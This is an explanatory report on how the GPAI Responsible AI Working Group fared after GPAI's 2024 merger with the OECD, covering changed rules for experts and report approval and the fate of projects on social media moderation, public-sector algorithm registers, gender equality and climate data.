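# The GPAI Responsible AI Working Group after the 2024 merger with the OECD

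## The working group before the merger, and why GPAI joined the OECD

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is an intergovernmental initiative in which governments and independent experts work on the responsible use of artificial intelligence. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it in 2020. Over the next four years, its experts ran their own projects in four working groups. One of these, the Responsible AI Working Group, worked on subjects including social media algorithms, pandemic forecasting and gender equality in AI. In July 2024, GPAI merged with the AI programme of the OECD, a much older and larger organisation, to form an "integrated partnership" that kept the GPAI name. European Union law also uses "GPAI" for "general-purpose AI", an unrelated term. The working group's projects did not stay together after the merger.

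The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compares national policies and negotiates common standards. In 2024 it had 38 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies. In its announcement of the merger, OECD (2024) described its 2019 Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Recommendation is not legally binding. It contains five principles, usually known as the OECD AI Principles. Under these principles, AI should benefit people and the planet and respect human rights and fairness. People should be able to know when they are dealing with an AI system and to challenge its results. Systems should stay secure and safe throughout their life, and whoever builds or operates them should answer for how they work. The Recommendation also makes five recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and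 training for workers. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) reprint the principles in an annex, and a country had to endorse them to join GPAI.

GPAI began as a Canadian idea with French backing. In Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), Andrew Wyckoff, a former OECD director, recounts that Canada first proposed an International Panel on AI, modelled on the United Nations panel that assesses climate science. Every G7 member except the United States supported the plan. The United States joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The name changed because the first Trump administration didn't want it to echo the climate panel. The United States also favoured the OECD as host. According to Wyckoff, Canada and France welcomed the convenience of this arrangement but really wanted an independent institution under their own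 leadership.

### How GPAI worked before July 2024

Ministers from all member countries met once a year as the GPAI Council. Officials met three times a year as the Executive Council and made most of the working decisions. A two-thirds majority could normally pass a proposal over a member's objection. A Steering Committee, with six seats for governments and six for experts, prepared the yearly project plan.

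All the experts belonged to the Multistakeholder Experts Group. Each government could nominate up to three, and others could nominate themselves. They served three-year terms as individuals, without pay. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) put the expected workload at six to eight hours a month. The experts were divided among four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

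Two separate sets of staff supported GPAI. The secretariat, at the OECD in Paris, served the ministers and officials, and its terms kept it out of the technical and substantive side of the experts' work. Nationally funded centres supported that side. CEIMIA, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, while Inria, the French national institute for computer science, supported the other two groups from Paris. A third centre, at the Japanese research institute NICT in Tokyo, came later and has worked mainly on generative AI.

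Governments had much more say over which projects went ahead than over what the experts wrote. The Executive Council approved the list of projects each year. Each project had at least three leads, who all had to agree to the finished report, and the working group's experts were solely responsible for it. Members could comment on drafts, but their approval was not required. Every publication carried a notice that GPAI was separate from the OECD and did not express the OECD's views. The merger changed these arrangements for everything that now appears as official GPAI work.

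### The Responsible AI Working Group

The working group's mandate was broad enough to cover almost any application of AI. According to the OECD's archive page *Working Group on Responsible AI*, the group's purpose was to contribute to the responsible development, use and governance of "human-centred AI systems", in line with the UN Sustainable Development Goals. In July 2020, GPAI had also set up a temporary subgroup on AI and pandemic response, prompted by COVID-19. The working group absorbed the subgroup in February 2022 and took over its projects.

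The last roster on GPAI's old website, *Working Group on Responsible AI*, lists 48 experts and three observers. Amir Banifatemi of XPRIZE, a foundation that runs technology competitions, and Francesca Rossi of IBM Research co-chaired the group. The members included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Virginia Dignum, and people from standards bodies, civil society and government. One observer came from the OECD and two from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture.

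Each year the group proposed projects, the Steering Committee assembled them into a work plan, and the Executive Council approved it. Project leads then carried out the research, often with outside contractors or partner organisations, and circulated drafts for comment. The whole Multistakeholder Experts Group reviewed the results before they went to the Council. Most of the reports came out in November or December, around the annual GPAI summit. The archive lists 20 titles from 2020 to 2023, including four annual reports by the group itself.

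Most of the subjects needed more than a year, and several projects ran longer. According to GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report*, experts defined the issues in 2021, studied them in more depth in 2022 and looked for partners and practical uses in 2023. On that schedule, the projects should have been reaching their intended users just as GPAI's future came into doubt. The 2024 work plan still contained six projects, including one on algorithmic transparency in government and one that mentored teams building AI products.

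### From the hosting agreement to New Delhi

The immediate cause of the merger was administrative. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under a memorandum of understanding with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. The concept note *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (GPAI, 2024) records that members spent part of 2023 negotiating a replacement without success, but does not explain why they failed. Members then backed a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, while they looked for a permanent arrangement.

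At GPAI's December 2023 summit in New Delhi, ministers issued a declaration promising to strengthen the partnership's "independent and unique identity", and nothing they said publicly at that point suggested a merger. But the Council also welcomed a proposal at the summit for a small working group to consider what GPAI should become.

Eighteen members joined that group at the start, and it met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it put two options to the Executive Council. GPAI could keep its existing structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could create a new joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the joint body the same day. Moving the secretariat would have left members less than four months to find a new host before the extension ran out, which probably counted against that option.

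Along with this choice, members gave instructions to keep GPAI's identity and brand, give countries inclusive representation, and preserve the link with the experts and the centres. The role of the centres was hard to settle. On 4 June the Executive Council approved a draft on condition that the drafters clarify what the centres would do. One member then asked for further wording, including on the equal standing of members and their oversight of the budget. The Executive Council approved the final text on 26 June and sent it to ministers, who had until 28 June to comment. If none did, the text would count as approved. The hosting arrangement expired two days after that deadline.

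Ministers announced the result at a later meeting in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024, when India chaired GPAI. Their declaration (GPAI, 2024), which has the concept note as its annex, describes an integrated partnership of all current OECD and GPAI members "on equal footing". The partnership began with 44 countries. The pledge of equality mattered most to the six GPAI countries outside the OECD (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore), since the new body would operate under the OECD's rules of procedure. The ministers also agreed to merge the two organisations' expert networks into a single expert community.

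The merger also changed how GPAI was funded. Previously, members were expected to fund the secretariat in equal shares, and the concept note gives the existing contribution as EUR 54,000. The new arrangement draws mainly on the OECD's core budget for AI. All OECD countries already contribute to that budget, so they pay no separate GPAI fee. Members that do not pay into it owe an annual fee, which the note initially set at EUR 20,000. For a country such as Senegal, this was a cut of almost two thirds. New members still pay EUR 20,000, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, which lists the current membership as 46 countries and the European Union. The centres remained outside this budget, and their own governments continued to fund them.

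### What had gone wrong

The lapse of a hosting agreement explains the timing of the merger better than it explains the decision to merge. GPAI's concept note justifies the merger on grounds of efficiency, since replacing two secretariats with one would reduce costs and duplication. Wyckoff, in a blunter Brookings commentary from September 2024, blames two countries' control of the organisation, an unstable budget and a confused mission, and finds that GPAI produced few useful outputs.

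Wyckoff knew GPAI well but was hardly a neutral observer. According to his Brookings profile, he spent more than a decade as the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, and his directorate hosted GPAI. He retired in July 2023, according to his OECD biography. In his commentary, he contrasts GPAI's record with the practical achievements of the OECD's AI work, which he had overseen, and predicts that the merger will solve GPAI's problems.

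Wyckoff complains that Canada and France, through the centres in Montreal and Paris, oversaw all the substantive work and left other members with little sense of ownership. But GPAI's written rules gave the centres an operational and administrative role, let the working groups elect their own co-chairs and left the approval of projects to all members. Still, the centres organised the meetings, managed most of the project money and hired the contractors. Since the experts were unpaid and had only a few hours a month, this would have given the centres a great deal of influence. Wyckoff goes too far when he adds that even the OECD had no clear channel for contributing, because the rules entitled it to an invitation to every working group and it had an observer in the Responsible AI group.

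The evidence on funding is firmer. GPAI told prospective members in 2021 that it would rely principally on voluntary contributions, and its 2022 rules still described members' equal shares as voluntary. Wyckoff links this uncertain funding to frequent staff turnover. He also notes that governments find it very hard to fund a centre that belongs to another government. He estimates that a new international body needs at least US$5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. If all 29 members had paid EUR 54,000 each, the secretariat would have received about EUR 1.6 million a year. The comparison is rough because that sum excludes what Canada, France and Japan spent on the centres, but it shows how little of GPAI's money was pooled.

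CEIMIA's figures most directly contradict Wyckoff's charge that GPAI produced few useful outputs. The Montreal centre's annual report for 2024–25, *Rapport d'activités*, counts 87 project outputs since 2021 and more than 60 organisations that have tested or adopted its results. The count covers CEIMIA's whole portfolio, including data governance and projects such as an open platform for British electricity data, so it doesn't measure the work of the Responsible AI Working Group alone. Of the 87 outputs, 35 date from the year to March 2025, and many of those will have appeared after Wyckoff wrote. The 52 from earlier years are still not a small number for a network of part-time volunteers. But the figures don't establish how useful the outputs were, because "tested or adopted" puts a brief trial in the same category as lasting use. CEIMIA also has as much reason to favour its own projects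 as Wyckoff has to favour the OECD.

Wyckoff regards confusion over GPAI's mission as perhaps the most fundamental problem. He writes that experts joined believing they would help to make AI policy, while the United States and some large European countries insisted from the outset that governments should make policy, in places like the OECD, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. In line with those governments' position, the 2022 rules directed GPAI to the application of AI "rather than" to high-level norms or policy, but they also allowed the working groups to make practical recommendations. The Responsible AI Working Group's publications support Wyckoff's account. It had already published recommendations for government action on climate change in 2021, and in July 2023 it published a paper arguing that nobody should release a state-of-the-art foundation model, the kind of large AI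 model on which other products are built, without a mechanism for detecting its output. This was a proposal for a fairly demanding rule, and the experts could publish it at the time without any government's agreement.

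## How the merger reorganised the experts and the approval of their work

GPAI's members kept all the expert groups when they agreed to the merger. Under the GPAI concept note of 26 June 2024, the Multistakeholder Experts Group merged with ONE AI, the OECD's network of AI experts, and the groups in both networks moved into a single "expert community". GPAI brought its four working groups, and ONE AI brought six, covering data and privacy, an AI index, risk and accountability, AI futures, AI incidents, and compute and climate. On paper, the Responsible AI Working Group became one of ten groups in a larger network.

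### New rules for experts

Member governments nominate experts to the new community. The Secretariat, the OECD staff who run the partnership, can invite others to improve the balance of disciplines, regions, sectors and gender. Nominations can come at any time and depend on what the work programme needs. Experts could once nominate themselves to GPAI, but the concept note doesn't include that option. A country that wants to join GPAI must now show that it can nominate knowledgeable experts, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

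The concept note sets no limit on how long an expert may serve. Under the OECD's July 2024 terms of reference for its own network, ONE AI, experts serve for one year at a time. The Secretariat takes attendance at meetings, and the co-chairs decide each year whom to keep. The Secretariat selects the co-chairs after consulting member countries, whereas GPAI's working groups had elected their own. ONE AI's groups are advisory and have no official standing in the OECD. Experts may not use a group's discussions or drafts for any outside purpose.

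The OECD wrote these terms for ONE AI, and the merged community may have different ones by now. But the concept note adopts "established OECD practices" for managing the experts, so GPAI's experts were probably joining a system that gave the Secretariat much more control than they were used to.

In return, the experts got a place in the governments' meetings. The co-chairs of the expert groups attend the Plenary, the partnership's main working body, as observers who can join the discussion but take no part in decisions. They were also given seats on the Steering Group, which prepares the Plenary's business and was expected to meet about once a month. Co-chairs with these seats can propose projects, but the Steering Group makes no decisions. It isn't clear whether the co-chairs still have the seats. The OECD's current description of the Steering Group lists countries, business, civil society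 and the three centres, but not the co-chairs. The description is only a summary, so the omission may mean nothing.

The concept note also contained a short transition plan. The expert groups would resume meeting in September 2024. The Secretariat, in consultation with the Steering Group, would look for gaps and duplication among the groups. The Plenary would receive an update on the experts' work before the end of the year.

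### What happened after July 2024

The Plenary met for the first time on 12 and 13 November 2024. The next day, AI Futures, one of the former ONE AI groups, held a meeting open to GPAI delegates and the wider expert community. According to OECD (2025), Yuko Harayama, the head of GPAI's Tokyo centre, presented three project ideas for 2025. One was on agentic AI, systems that can take actions and pursue goals with some independence. The others were on "red lines" for AI in high-risk industries and on making AI safe by design. GPAI's member governments were reviewing the same ideas in parallel.

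The experts liked the proposals but thought their group was best at writing scenarios of how AI might develop and how it might affect particular sectors. According to OECD (2025), the group began two projects when it met again in March 2025, one on scenarios for AI capabilities and one on agentic AI. Neither red lines nor safety by design was on the agenda, though other parts of the partnership may have taken them up.

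Ministers met in Belgrade on 4 December 2024. According to the record of the meeting by GPAI (2024), the Secretariat reported on the Plenary and outlined the projects it was preparing for 2025, and the heads of the three centres presented the experts' activities. No co-chair of an expert group appears on the attendance list, but the list mainly covers heads of delegation. In the declaration from the meeting, GPAI (2024) confirmed that the partnership's official name would be GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". The ministers promised further work on many topics but named no expert group.

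The best available guide to the present groups is the menu on the OECD's AI website. This is how the ten groups of 2024 compare with the menu in late November 2026:

| Group in the 2024 concept note | Original network | Menu entry in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | GPAI | Responsible AI |
| Data governance | GPAI | Data Governance |
| Future of work | GPAI | Future of Work |
| Innovation and commercialisation | GPAI | Innovation & Commercialisation |
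| AI data and privacy | ONE AI | AI, Data & Privacy |
| AI risk and accountability | ONE AI | AI Risk & Accountability |
| AI futures | ONE AI | AI Futures |
| AI incidents | ONE AI | AI Incidents |
| Compute and climate | ONE AI | AI Compute |
| AI index | ONE AI | No group; the index itself is now online |

The OECD menu also has entries for generative AI, AI in government, AI and health, and a programme on work and skills. In November 2025, it still included the AI index group and "AI Compute & Climate", and had no entry for AI in government. Someone has therefore edited the list since then but left "Responsible AI" on it.

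The menu entry is weak evidence that the group is still active, because it could also lead to an archive. OECD's *AI Compute* describes who takes part in that expert group, whereas the OECD page on the Responsible AI Working Group consists of its old mandate, an archive of its reports and six projects from the 2024 work plan, which the group is pursuing "under the previous governance of GPAI". The newest documents on the group's profile page, OECD's *Responsible AI Working Group*, date from 3 December 2024.

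So the name and the old description of the group's purpose survive. None of the other current groups clearly descends from the working group. The new entry on AI in government overlaps with the working group's project on algorithmic transparency, but that doesn't establish a link. No published decision to dissolve the working group has been found, and the archive page does not amount to one. The group may have stopped meeting without a formal decision, or its members may have gradually moved to other groups.

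The size of the expert community is uncertain. The OECD reports over 500 experts on its main GPAI page but "240+" in *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. The smaller figure may be old, since it appears beside an outdated count of 44 member countries, or it may cover only the experts who came from GPAI. The OECD does not explain the difference.

### One report, three sets of rules

The working group's November 2024 report on social media governance came out after the merger but under the old rules. Experts wrote it, and the working group itself declassified it, meaning that it formally agreed to make the report public. The group had done the same in May 2024 with *Social Media Governance Policy Brief*, on the European Union's Digital Services Act, by Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024).

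No government had to approve either text. The OECD now keeps the working group's reports under a disclaimer that the experts planned them before the merger, that GPAI and OECD members therefore did not approve them, and that nobody should take them to reflect members' positions.

Projects from the 2024 work plan kept this freedom long after the merger. In *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models*, Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025) reported on the safety of generative AI for a project that cut across all four GPAI working groups. Their report is dated June 2025, and they added to it that September, 14 months after the merger. It has the same disclaimer, and the project itself declassified it.

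If the social media experts wanted to publish their report as official GPAI work under the new rules, the subject would first need a place in the programme of work, which the Plenary approves. The Secretariat would draft an outline with the relevant experts and take it to the Steering Group and the Plenary for comments. It would then write the full report in consultation with the experts. The Plenary's members would have to approve and declassify the finished text by consensus, at a meeting or in writing. The report would then appear with the GPAI and OECD logos.

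Consensus is hard to reach among 46 countries and the European Union. The social media project included a pilot study of political hate speech in India, so the consensus rule would have given India an effective veto over a report on its own politics, which it did not have under the old rules. There is no sign that India would have used it, and the experts had presented their first results at the 2023 summit India hosted in New Delhi.

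The Belgrade meeting gives some idea of how consensus works in practice. According to the GPAI record, someone suggested that the declaration refer to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Members did not all agree, so the chair proposed keeping the text they had already negotiated. One delegation also submitted a written note limiting its interpretation of the word "gender". A month earlier, the working group had finished a report calling for "transformative" AI policy on gender equality. Governments may well be less particular about an expert report than about a ministerial declaration, but the gender report would probably not have passed through the Plenary unchanged.

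Agentic AI allows a more direct comparison, because experts have dealt with it under both sets of rules. Cortés and colleagues recommended that governments challenge companies to stop developing it. The official paper, OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), compares existing definitions of agentic AI, relates them to the OECD's definition of an AI system and provides data on how widely people use agentic AI. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, two OECD staff members prepared the paper. They presented it in November 2025 to the fourth Plenary and to a workshop of more than 190 experts. It came out on 13 February 2026, 15 months after Harayama proposed the subject.

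The experts narrowed the project at least partly by themselves, so it would be unfair to blame governments for the paper's caution. Harayama had proposed an analysis of benefits and risks, with a framework for classifying agentic systems, but experts at the November 2024 meeting asked for a clearly defined subject. By March 2025, before any Plenary had seen a draft, the group's stated aims were to collect definitions and find examples. However, the new process most likely does rule out an official report with a recommendation as blunt as the one from Cortés and colleagues.

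The social media experts' one other option would be to run their work as a GPAI Associated Project. Under an annex to the GPAI concept note, they would send a proposal to members through the Secretariat, and members would have three weeks to comment on it and on the use of the associated label. The annex does not specify what happens if a member objects. It also does not require members to approve the finished report, so the experts would keep control of what they wrote. But they would have to publish it under a separate logo and find their own money, which in practice means relying on the centres, because the partnership's budget does not cover associated projects.

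This restores much of the old independence, but it suits some kinds of work better than others. OECD's *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community's Innovation Workshop* reserves the GPAI brand for consensus-based policy projects and the associated brand for exploratory, applied ones. The hate speech pilot would fit the associated brand quite well, but a brief on how to use an EU law would be an awkward fit.

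Experts need the centres' interest as well as their money. The centres develop ideas for associated projects at an annual workshop, which drew over 170 people to Tokyo in May 2025. According to CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), 75 people attended the 2026 workshop in Brazil, and the event shapes the associated work plan.

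The merger helped experts who mainly want to inform governments. Governments could easily ignore a report from the old working group because they had never had to agree to it, but the new process obliges them to read drafts and take a position. In a little over a year, the agentic AI project went from an idea at an expert meeting to a subject that ministers discussed. For experts who want to tell governments something unwelcome, however, the merger was a serious loss. The associated route makes up for only some of it, because a report published that way doesn't have GPAI's full backing.

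### The people and the agenda

Some of the working group's leading members are still active in the partnership. Francesca Rossi, who co-chaired the working group, co-chairs AI Futures. Rossi presented the group's plans for agentic AI in March 2025 and a year later co-wrote the OECD's *What agentic AI is and does*, a post introducing the finished paper.

The merger does not explain this. OECD (2023) lists Rossi and Stuart Russell, another member of the working group, as co-chairs of AI Futures at its first meeting in July 2023, a year before GPAI and the OECD merged. Amir Banifatemi, the working group's other co-chair, and Virginia Dignum also took part. Well-known experts like these tend to sit on several international bodies at once, so their roles are little evidence of what happened to the group's other members.

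OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI* (2025) lists Banifatemi among the speakers and moderators at the Tokyo workshop. Alistair Knott, who helped lead the social media project, co-wrote the June 2025 report on generative AI with five others. These later activities were individual and do not show that the working group itself continued.

The agenda has changed more than the people. In Belgrade, ministers had committed GPAI to work on environmental impacts, inclusion, gender and barriers facing people with disabilities, among other topics. Much of this was already familiar to the working group. When ministers met again in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, they highlighted different projects (GPAI, 2026). They wanted better data on AI policy, computing capacity and investment, and wider use of the reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced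 AI. They also wanted more analysis of agentic AI, more tools in the OECD's online catalogue for trustworthy AI, a policy toolkit for GPAI members and other countries, and a study of AI in agriculture and other sectors.

Social media, pandemics, climate, biodiversity and gender equality are missing from that list. The catalogue of tools is closest to the working group's old concerns, since the group had spent two years helping developers put responsible AI into practice. The list covers only the projects that ministers chose to highlight, so the full work programme may contain more. The ministers also described the Belgrade Declaration as a guide to GPAI's work, so the declaration's broader list of topics formally remains in place.

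## Projects that ended their GPAI work with the 2024 reports

The working group had six projects in progress when GPAI merged with the OECD. The OECD's archive page lists them as social media governance, algorithmic transparency in the public sector, gender equality and diversity, a responsible AI strategy for the environment, digital ecosystems for communities, and Scaling Responsible AI Solutions, which mentored teams building AI products. Their last official GPAI reports came out in November 2024.

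The mentoring project is the only one of the six that the centres name in their plans for 2026. The algorithmic transparency project led to further work with the British government. Weave, a public store of British electricity data, may be a successor to the climate work. The social media experts wanted to run a much larger study, but GPAI's part in their project ended before they could.

### Social media governance

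Social media companies use AI classifiers to find harmful posts, and each company trains its classifiers on its own private collection of labelled examples. *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers* (Chakraborti, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) objects that companies therefore use different definitions of harm, that outsiders can't see how the labels were chosen, and that each company has less data than it would if they all pooled their examples.

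They propose one shared training set for each region, with each post labelled by a representative sample of the people who live there. The annotators choose whether the platform should remove the post, show it to fewer people ("downrank"), leave it alone or show it to more people ("uprank"). They aren't asked whether it counts as hate speech. Each choice makes them weigh free speech against safety. A classifier can learn from their answers to predict which action most people would choose for a new post and how opinion would divide. Platforms could then moderate more leniently where people disagree. Legal bans would still override the annotators.

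Being lenient when people disagree about a post carries a risk in politics. If much of the majority population sees nothing wrong with a post attacking a minority, opinion will be divided, and the scheme would be lenient on the kind of post that worries people most.

The team tried its method in India, where political hate speech often leads to violence. In 2023, ten annotators labelled about 1,000 tweets from two elections. In 2024, 17 annotators labelled another 333 tweets, and 20 labelled 355 political memes. Chakraborti and colleagues put the full set of tweets at 1,340, which fits these figures. They also say that 790 of the tweets concern the 2019 national election, but the figures they add up to get that number total 940.

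The annotators agreed unanimously on only 39 of the 333 new tweets and 27 of the 355 memes. On 109 tweets and 207 memes, their answers spanned the whole scale, so presumably at least one person wanted to remove the post and another wanted to promote it. This measure exaggerates the division, because a single unusual answer can stretch the range that far. It may also make memes look more divisive than they are, because annotators had to label every meme but could skip tweets, and more answers mean more chances of an outlier.

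The team then trained three language models, first on 7,553 tweets from an existing dataset of hateful and offensive posts and then on 80% of its own tweets, keeping the other 20% for testing. The best model, RoBERTa, chose the correct label out of four 78% of the time, and the other two scored 74% and 72%. RoBERTa's accuracy rose to 82% when the team merged the labels into two groups, one for "remove" and "downrank" and one for the milder options. These are decent results for so little data, but accuracy is measured against a single correct label for each tweet, so it doesn't show whether a model can predict how people will divide, which is the most original part of the proposal.

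Platforms that downrank a post also have to decide how far to lower it. People are poor at rating hatefulness directly on a numerical scale, so the team showed 25 annotators pairs of tweets and asked which was more hateful. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, converts such choices into a score for each tweet. Under this model, if two tweets have scores *a* and *b*, the chance of an annotator picking the first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The team then calculated the scores that best fit all the choices.

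This worked fairly well for ten tweets that the annotators compared in every possible pairing. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean the same order) with the labels from the earlier exercise. For the wider set, in which most tweets appeared in only one or a few pairs, the correlation was 0.02, or practically none. A variant of the model raised it to 0.92, but that variant started from the earlier labels, so the researchers warn that a high figure was to be expected.

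These results matter for a larger study, which would need to compare enough pairs of tweets without comparing them all, because ten tweets make 45 pairs but 1,000 make almost half a million. It would also need different annotators, since all 17 people who labelled the new tweets listed a university degree, ten came from West Bengal and none was over 50. Chakraborti and colleagues describe the work as a pilot for developing tools, and don't present the annotators as a fair sample of India.

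The experts concluded that the results for tweets justified a larger study and that memes needed more pilot work first. They evidently expected to continue, since an earlier conference paper from the pilot, *Towards a crowdsourced framework for online hate speech moderation*, had called it the first stage of a multi-year GPAI project. The pilot did not use a representative sample of the public, so the project has not tested the idea of having such a group label posts for a whole region.

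The project's May 2024 brief on the Digital Services Act dealt with a different obstacle, researchers' limited access to the platforms. The Act lets approved independent researchers study the risks that very large platforms create, and the EU was still discussing the detailed rules. Knott and colleagues argued that researchers should be able to run A/B tests, which show two versions of a feature to different groups of users and compare the results. Without an experiment, it is hard to tell whether a recommendation algorithm changed what people like or just followed their existing tastes.

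Companies might object that such tests would expose their secrets, and users might not want to be part of an experiment. Knott and colleagues answer that researchers can publish results without revealing company secrets or personal data, and that the EU could require consent and oversight, as in medical trials. The comparison with medicine is good for consent but less helpful for harm to people outside the trial, who may also see what the test group posts.

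### The claim of influence on the EU AI Act

According to the OECD archive, the social media project's 2023 work influenced both the EU AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The archive doesn't identify any specific provision or explain how the work had this influence. The claim is most likely based on the working group's July 2023 paper calling for compulsory detection mechanisms.

Article 50 of the AI Act contains something similar. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible, so that others can detect it as artificial. The timing fits too, because the EU's negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, five months after the paper.

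But many other people were proposing the same thing. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated content. The Act's rule is also weaker than what the experts wanted, since it doesn't require a working detector before a model is released. The OECD page doesn't point to an amendment that cited the paper or a negotiator who remembered using it, either of which would be better evidence of influence. The experts argued publicly for something close to what became law and may have contributed to it, but that evidence isn't enough to support the claim that they were influential.

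### Algorithmic transparency in the public sector

The working group ran this project with GPAI's Data Governance Working Group to study how governments can tell people about the algorithms that affect them, for example in decisions about benefits or visas. The project's first report, in May 2024, sorted the methods by who starts the process. Governments can publish information unprompted, usually in an online register of algorithms, or release it in response to an information request or a court order.

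*Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024) summarises the first report, which found 75 active registers worldwide. The United States had 37, partly because a 2020 executive order requires federal agencies to list their uses of AI. Most registers covered only a few systems and gave too little information to evaluate them. This may be because governments do not know what they are supposed to report, want to protect trade secrets and security, or fear a public backlash.

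In a companion report with the same title, Arriagada and Garrido (2024) examined three registers through interviews with nine people, official documents and the registers' own websites:

| Register | Run by | Entries in late 2024 | Details per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algoritmos Públicos, Chile | A university | 101 | 17–19 |
| Public Sector Tech Watch, EU | European Commission | 1,666, of which 1,342 were AI systems | 46 |
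| Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, UK | National government | 9 | 37–72 |

The British register described each system in depth but covered so few that readers could infer nothing from a system's absence. The European register was much broader but gave less detail on each case. Neither necessarily helps someone who wants to know why an algorithm rejected their application, because a register describes the system and not the individual decision.

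Chile provides the best evidence that a register can change policy. The university team began in 2021 with 25 algorithms from press releases, websites and other public sources. The team and Chile's Transparency Council, a public body, then asked institutions directly and found 90 systems in use. Public information was available on only 11 of them. This finding led the Council to issue voluntary recommendations in August 2024 on what institutions should publish.

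Arriagada and Garrido weren't independent of their subject. They wrote the reports at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, which runs the Chilean register, and colleagues from all three registers collaborated on the case studies. This probably gave them better access, but it is a reason for caution about their praise for the Chilean site. They do acknowledge some weaknesses, including that the site lacks stable funding and that officials and researchers are the main users of all three registers. The teams behind the registers generally hadn't evaluated the registers' performance.

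The project recommends that governments agree on a minimum set of details for every entry, publish in open formats, update entries regularly and write in plain language for a defined audience. A decision tree helps officials choose a method based on questions such as whether an algorithm affects citizens' rights. Arriagada and Garrido favour a public register for systems with a broad and continuing effect on people. They think answering requests may be enough when the effect is limited or the system is for internal use.

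Relying on requests is a weak approach because people can hardly ask about a system they have never heard of. In Chile, they had no public information to alert them to 79 of the 90 systems. The proposed measures of success are also limited, because counting entries, visits and downloads would show whether people use a register but not whether anyone has used it to challenge a bad decision.

The work continued in Britain. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* by CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, CEIMIA formed a partnership in 2025 with the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to improve the British template, write guidance for public bodies and publicise the standard. CEIMIA describes this as the second phase of the work. The OECD's 2026 post *Designing transparency for government AI* presents the partnership under the brand of the GPAI centres. It reports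 that the partnership had produced recommendations, which the British government was considering for a future update.

The British register grew from nine records to 125 in little more than a year, mainly because the government made publication mandatory. The project deserves little of the credit. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, by Hess-Rheingans, Hart and colleagues, dates the requirement to 2024, before the partnership began. The OECD post gives the date as 2025, but the case studies of November 2024 already mention the requirement.

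The research has also had some use outside GPAI. Derechos Digitales (2026), a digital rights organisation in Latin America, cites the project's first report in a transparency tool for public-sector AI that it released in September 2026, almost two years after the project's last publication.

### Gender equality and diversity

AI systems learn from data full of stereotypes and gaps, and can reproduce them in decisions about people's lives. In 2023 the gender project reviewed research and initiatives on this problem and spoke to people from marginalised groups. In 2024 it worked with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, to turn the results into advice for governments.

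More than 200 people from over 50 countries took part, according to CEIMIA's annual report. The project produced a report with 14 main recommendations and a separate guide to putting them into practice, both available in English, French and Spanish. Mila launched the report and guide on 26 November 2024 at an event with more than 100 participants, some online.

"Transformative" here means that governments should go beyond symbolic inclusion and change how institutions work. The recommendations centre AI policy on human rights and on how different kinds of discrimination combine. The guide sets out a staged process for governments, with policy tools and examples that officials can adapt. This format is sensible because a government that already accepts the principle of equality mainly needs help with what to do next.

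CEIMIA's figures only measure participation. The total of 200 people covers outreach as well as consultations and expert round tables, so some of them may have had little say in the recommendations. CEIMIA's summary of the project's impact doesn't name any government that has adopted the recommendations. The project delivered what it had promised, but its influence on policy is unknown.

### The environment strategy and Weave

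The environment project, known as RAISE, covered climate change and biodiversity. Its experts published recommendations for governments on climate in 2021 and on biodiversity in 2022, and held a workshop in 2023 on getting governments and others to act on their advice. The working group's last publication in this area was *AI for Net Zero: Assessing Readiness for AI*, in November 2024. Net zero means emitting no more greenhouse gas than is removed from the atmosphere.

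Weave, an open store of household electricity data from British smart meters, could be the practical result of this work. CEIMIA developed it with the Centre for AI and Climate, using more than £1.2 million from the British government. Researchers can use the data to study local demand, which should help network operators manage electricity supply with less fossil fuel.

*Weave Half Hourly Energy Consumption*, from the British network operator SSEN, describes how the store works. Four operators collect half-hourly readings and add them up for all the homes on each local power line, or feeder. The data cover 2 million meters on 100,000 feeders, so each total combines about 20 homes on average. Adding up the readings makes it harder to see what any one household is doing, but researchers can still compare demand between small areas.

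CEIMIA describes Weave as the largest open collection of smart-meter data in the world and says people in more than 40 countries have downloaded data from it. Energy Systems Catapult's *Weave* (2025) announced a public webinar that April, with examples of how people had used the data.

Weave's connection to RAISE is less clear. CEIMIA presents Weave as a concrete step towards a long-standing aim of using AI to reach net zero, and refers to its "earlier work" on climate change and AI. The accompanying link opens a file named "climate-change-and-ai", which matches the title of the working group's 2021 recommendations, not that of the 2024 report. SSEN credits CEIMIA and the Centre for AI and Climate for Weave, and its introduction does not mention GPAI. The 2021 work probably helped to establish the need for better energy data. But Weave has its own partners and funding, and nothing links it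 specifically to the readiness report, so it is better to describe it as related to RAISE than as a continuation of it.

### What became of each project

The digital ecosystems project looked at case studies of technology that communities could use for their own purposes, and aimed to develop templates from them. Its report came out in November 2024.

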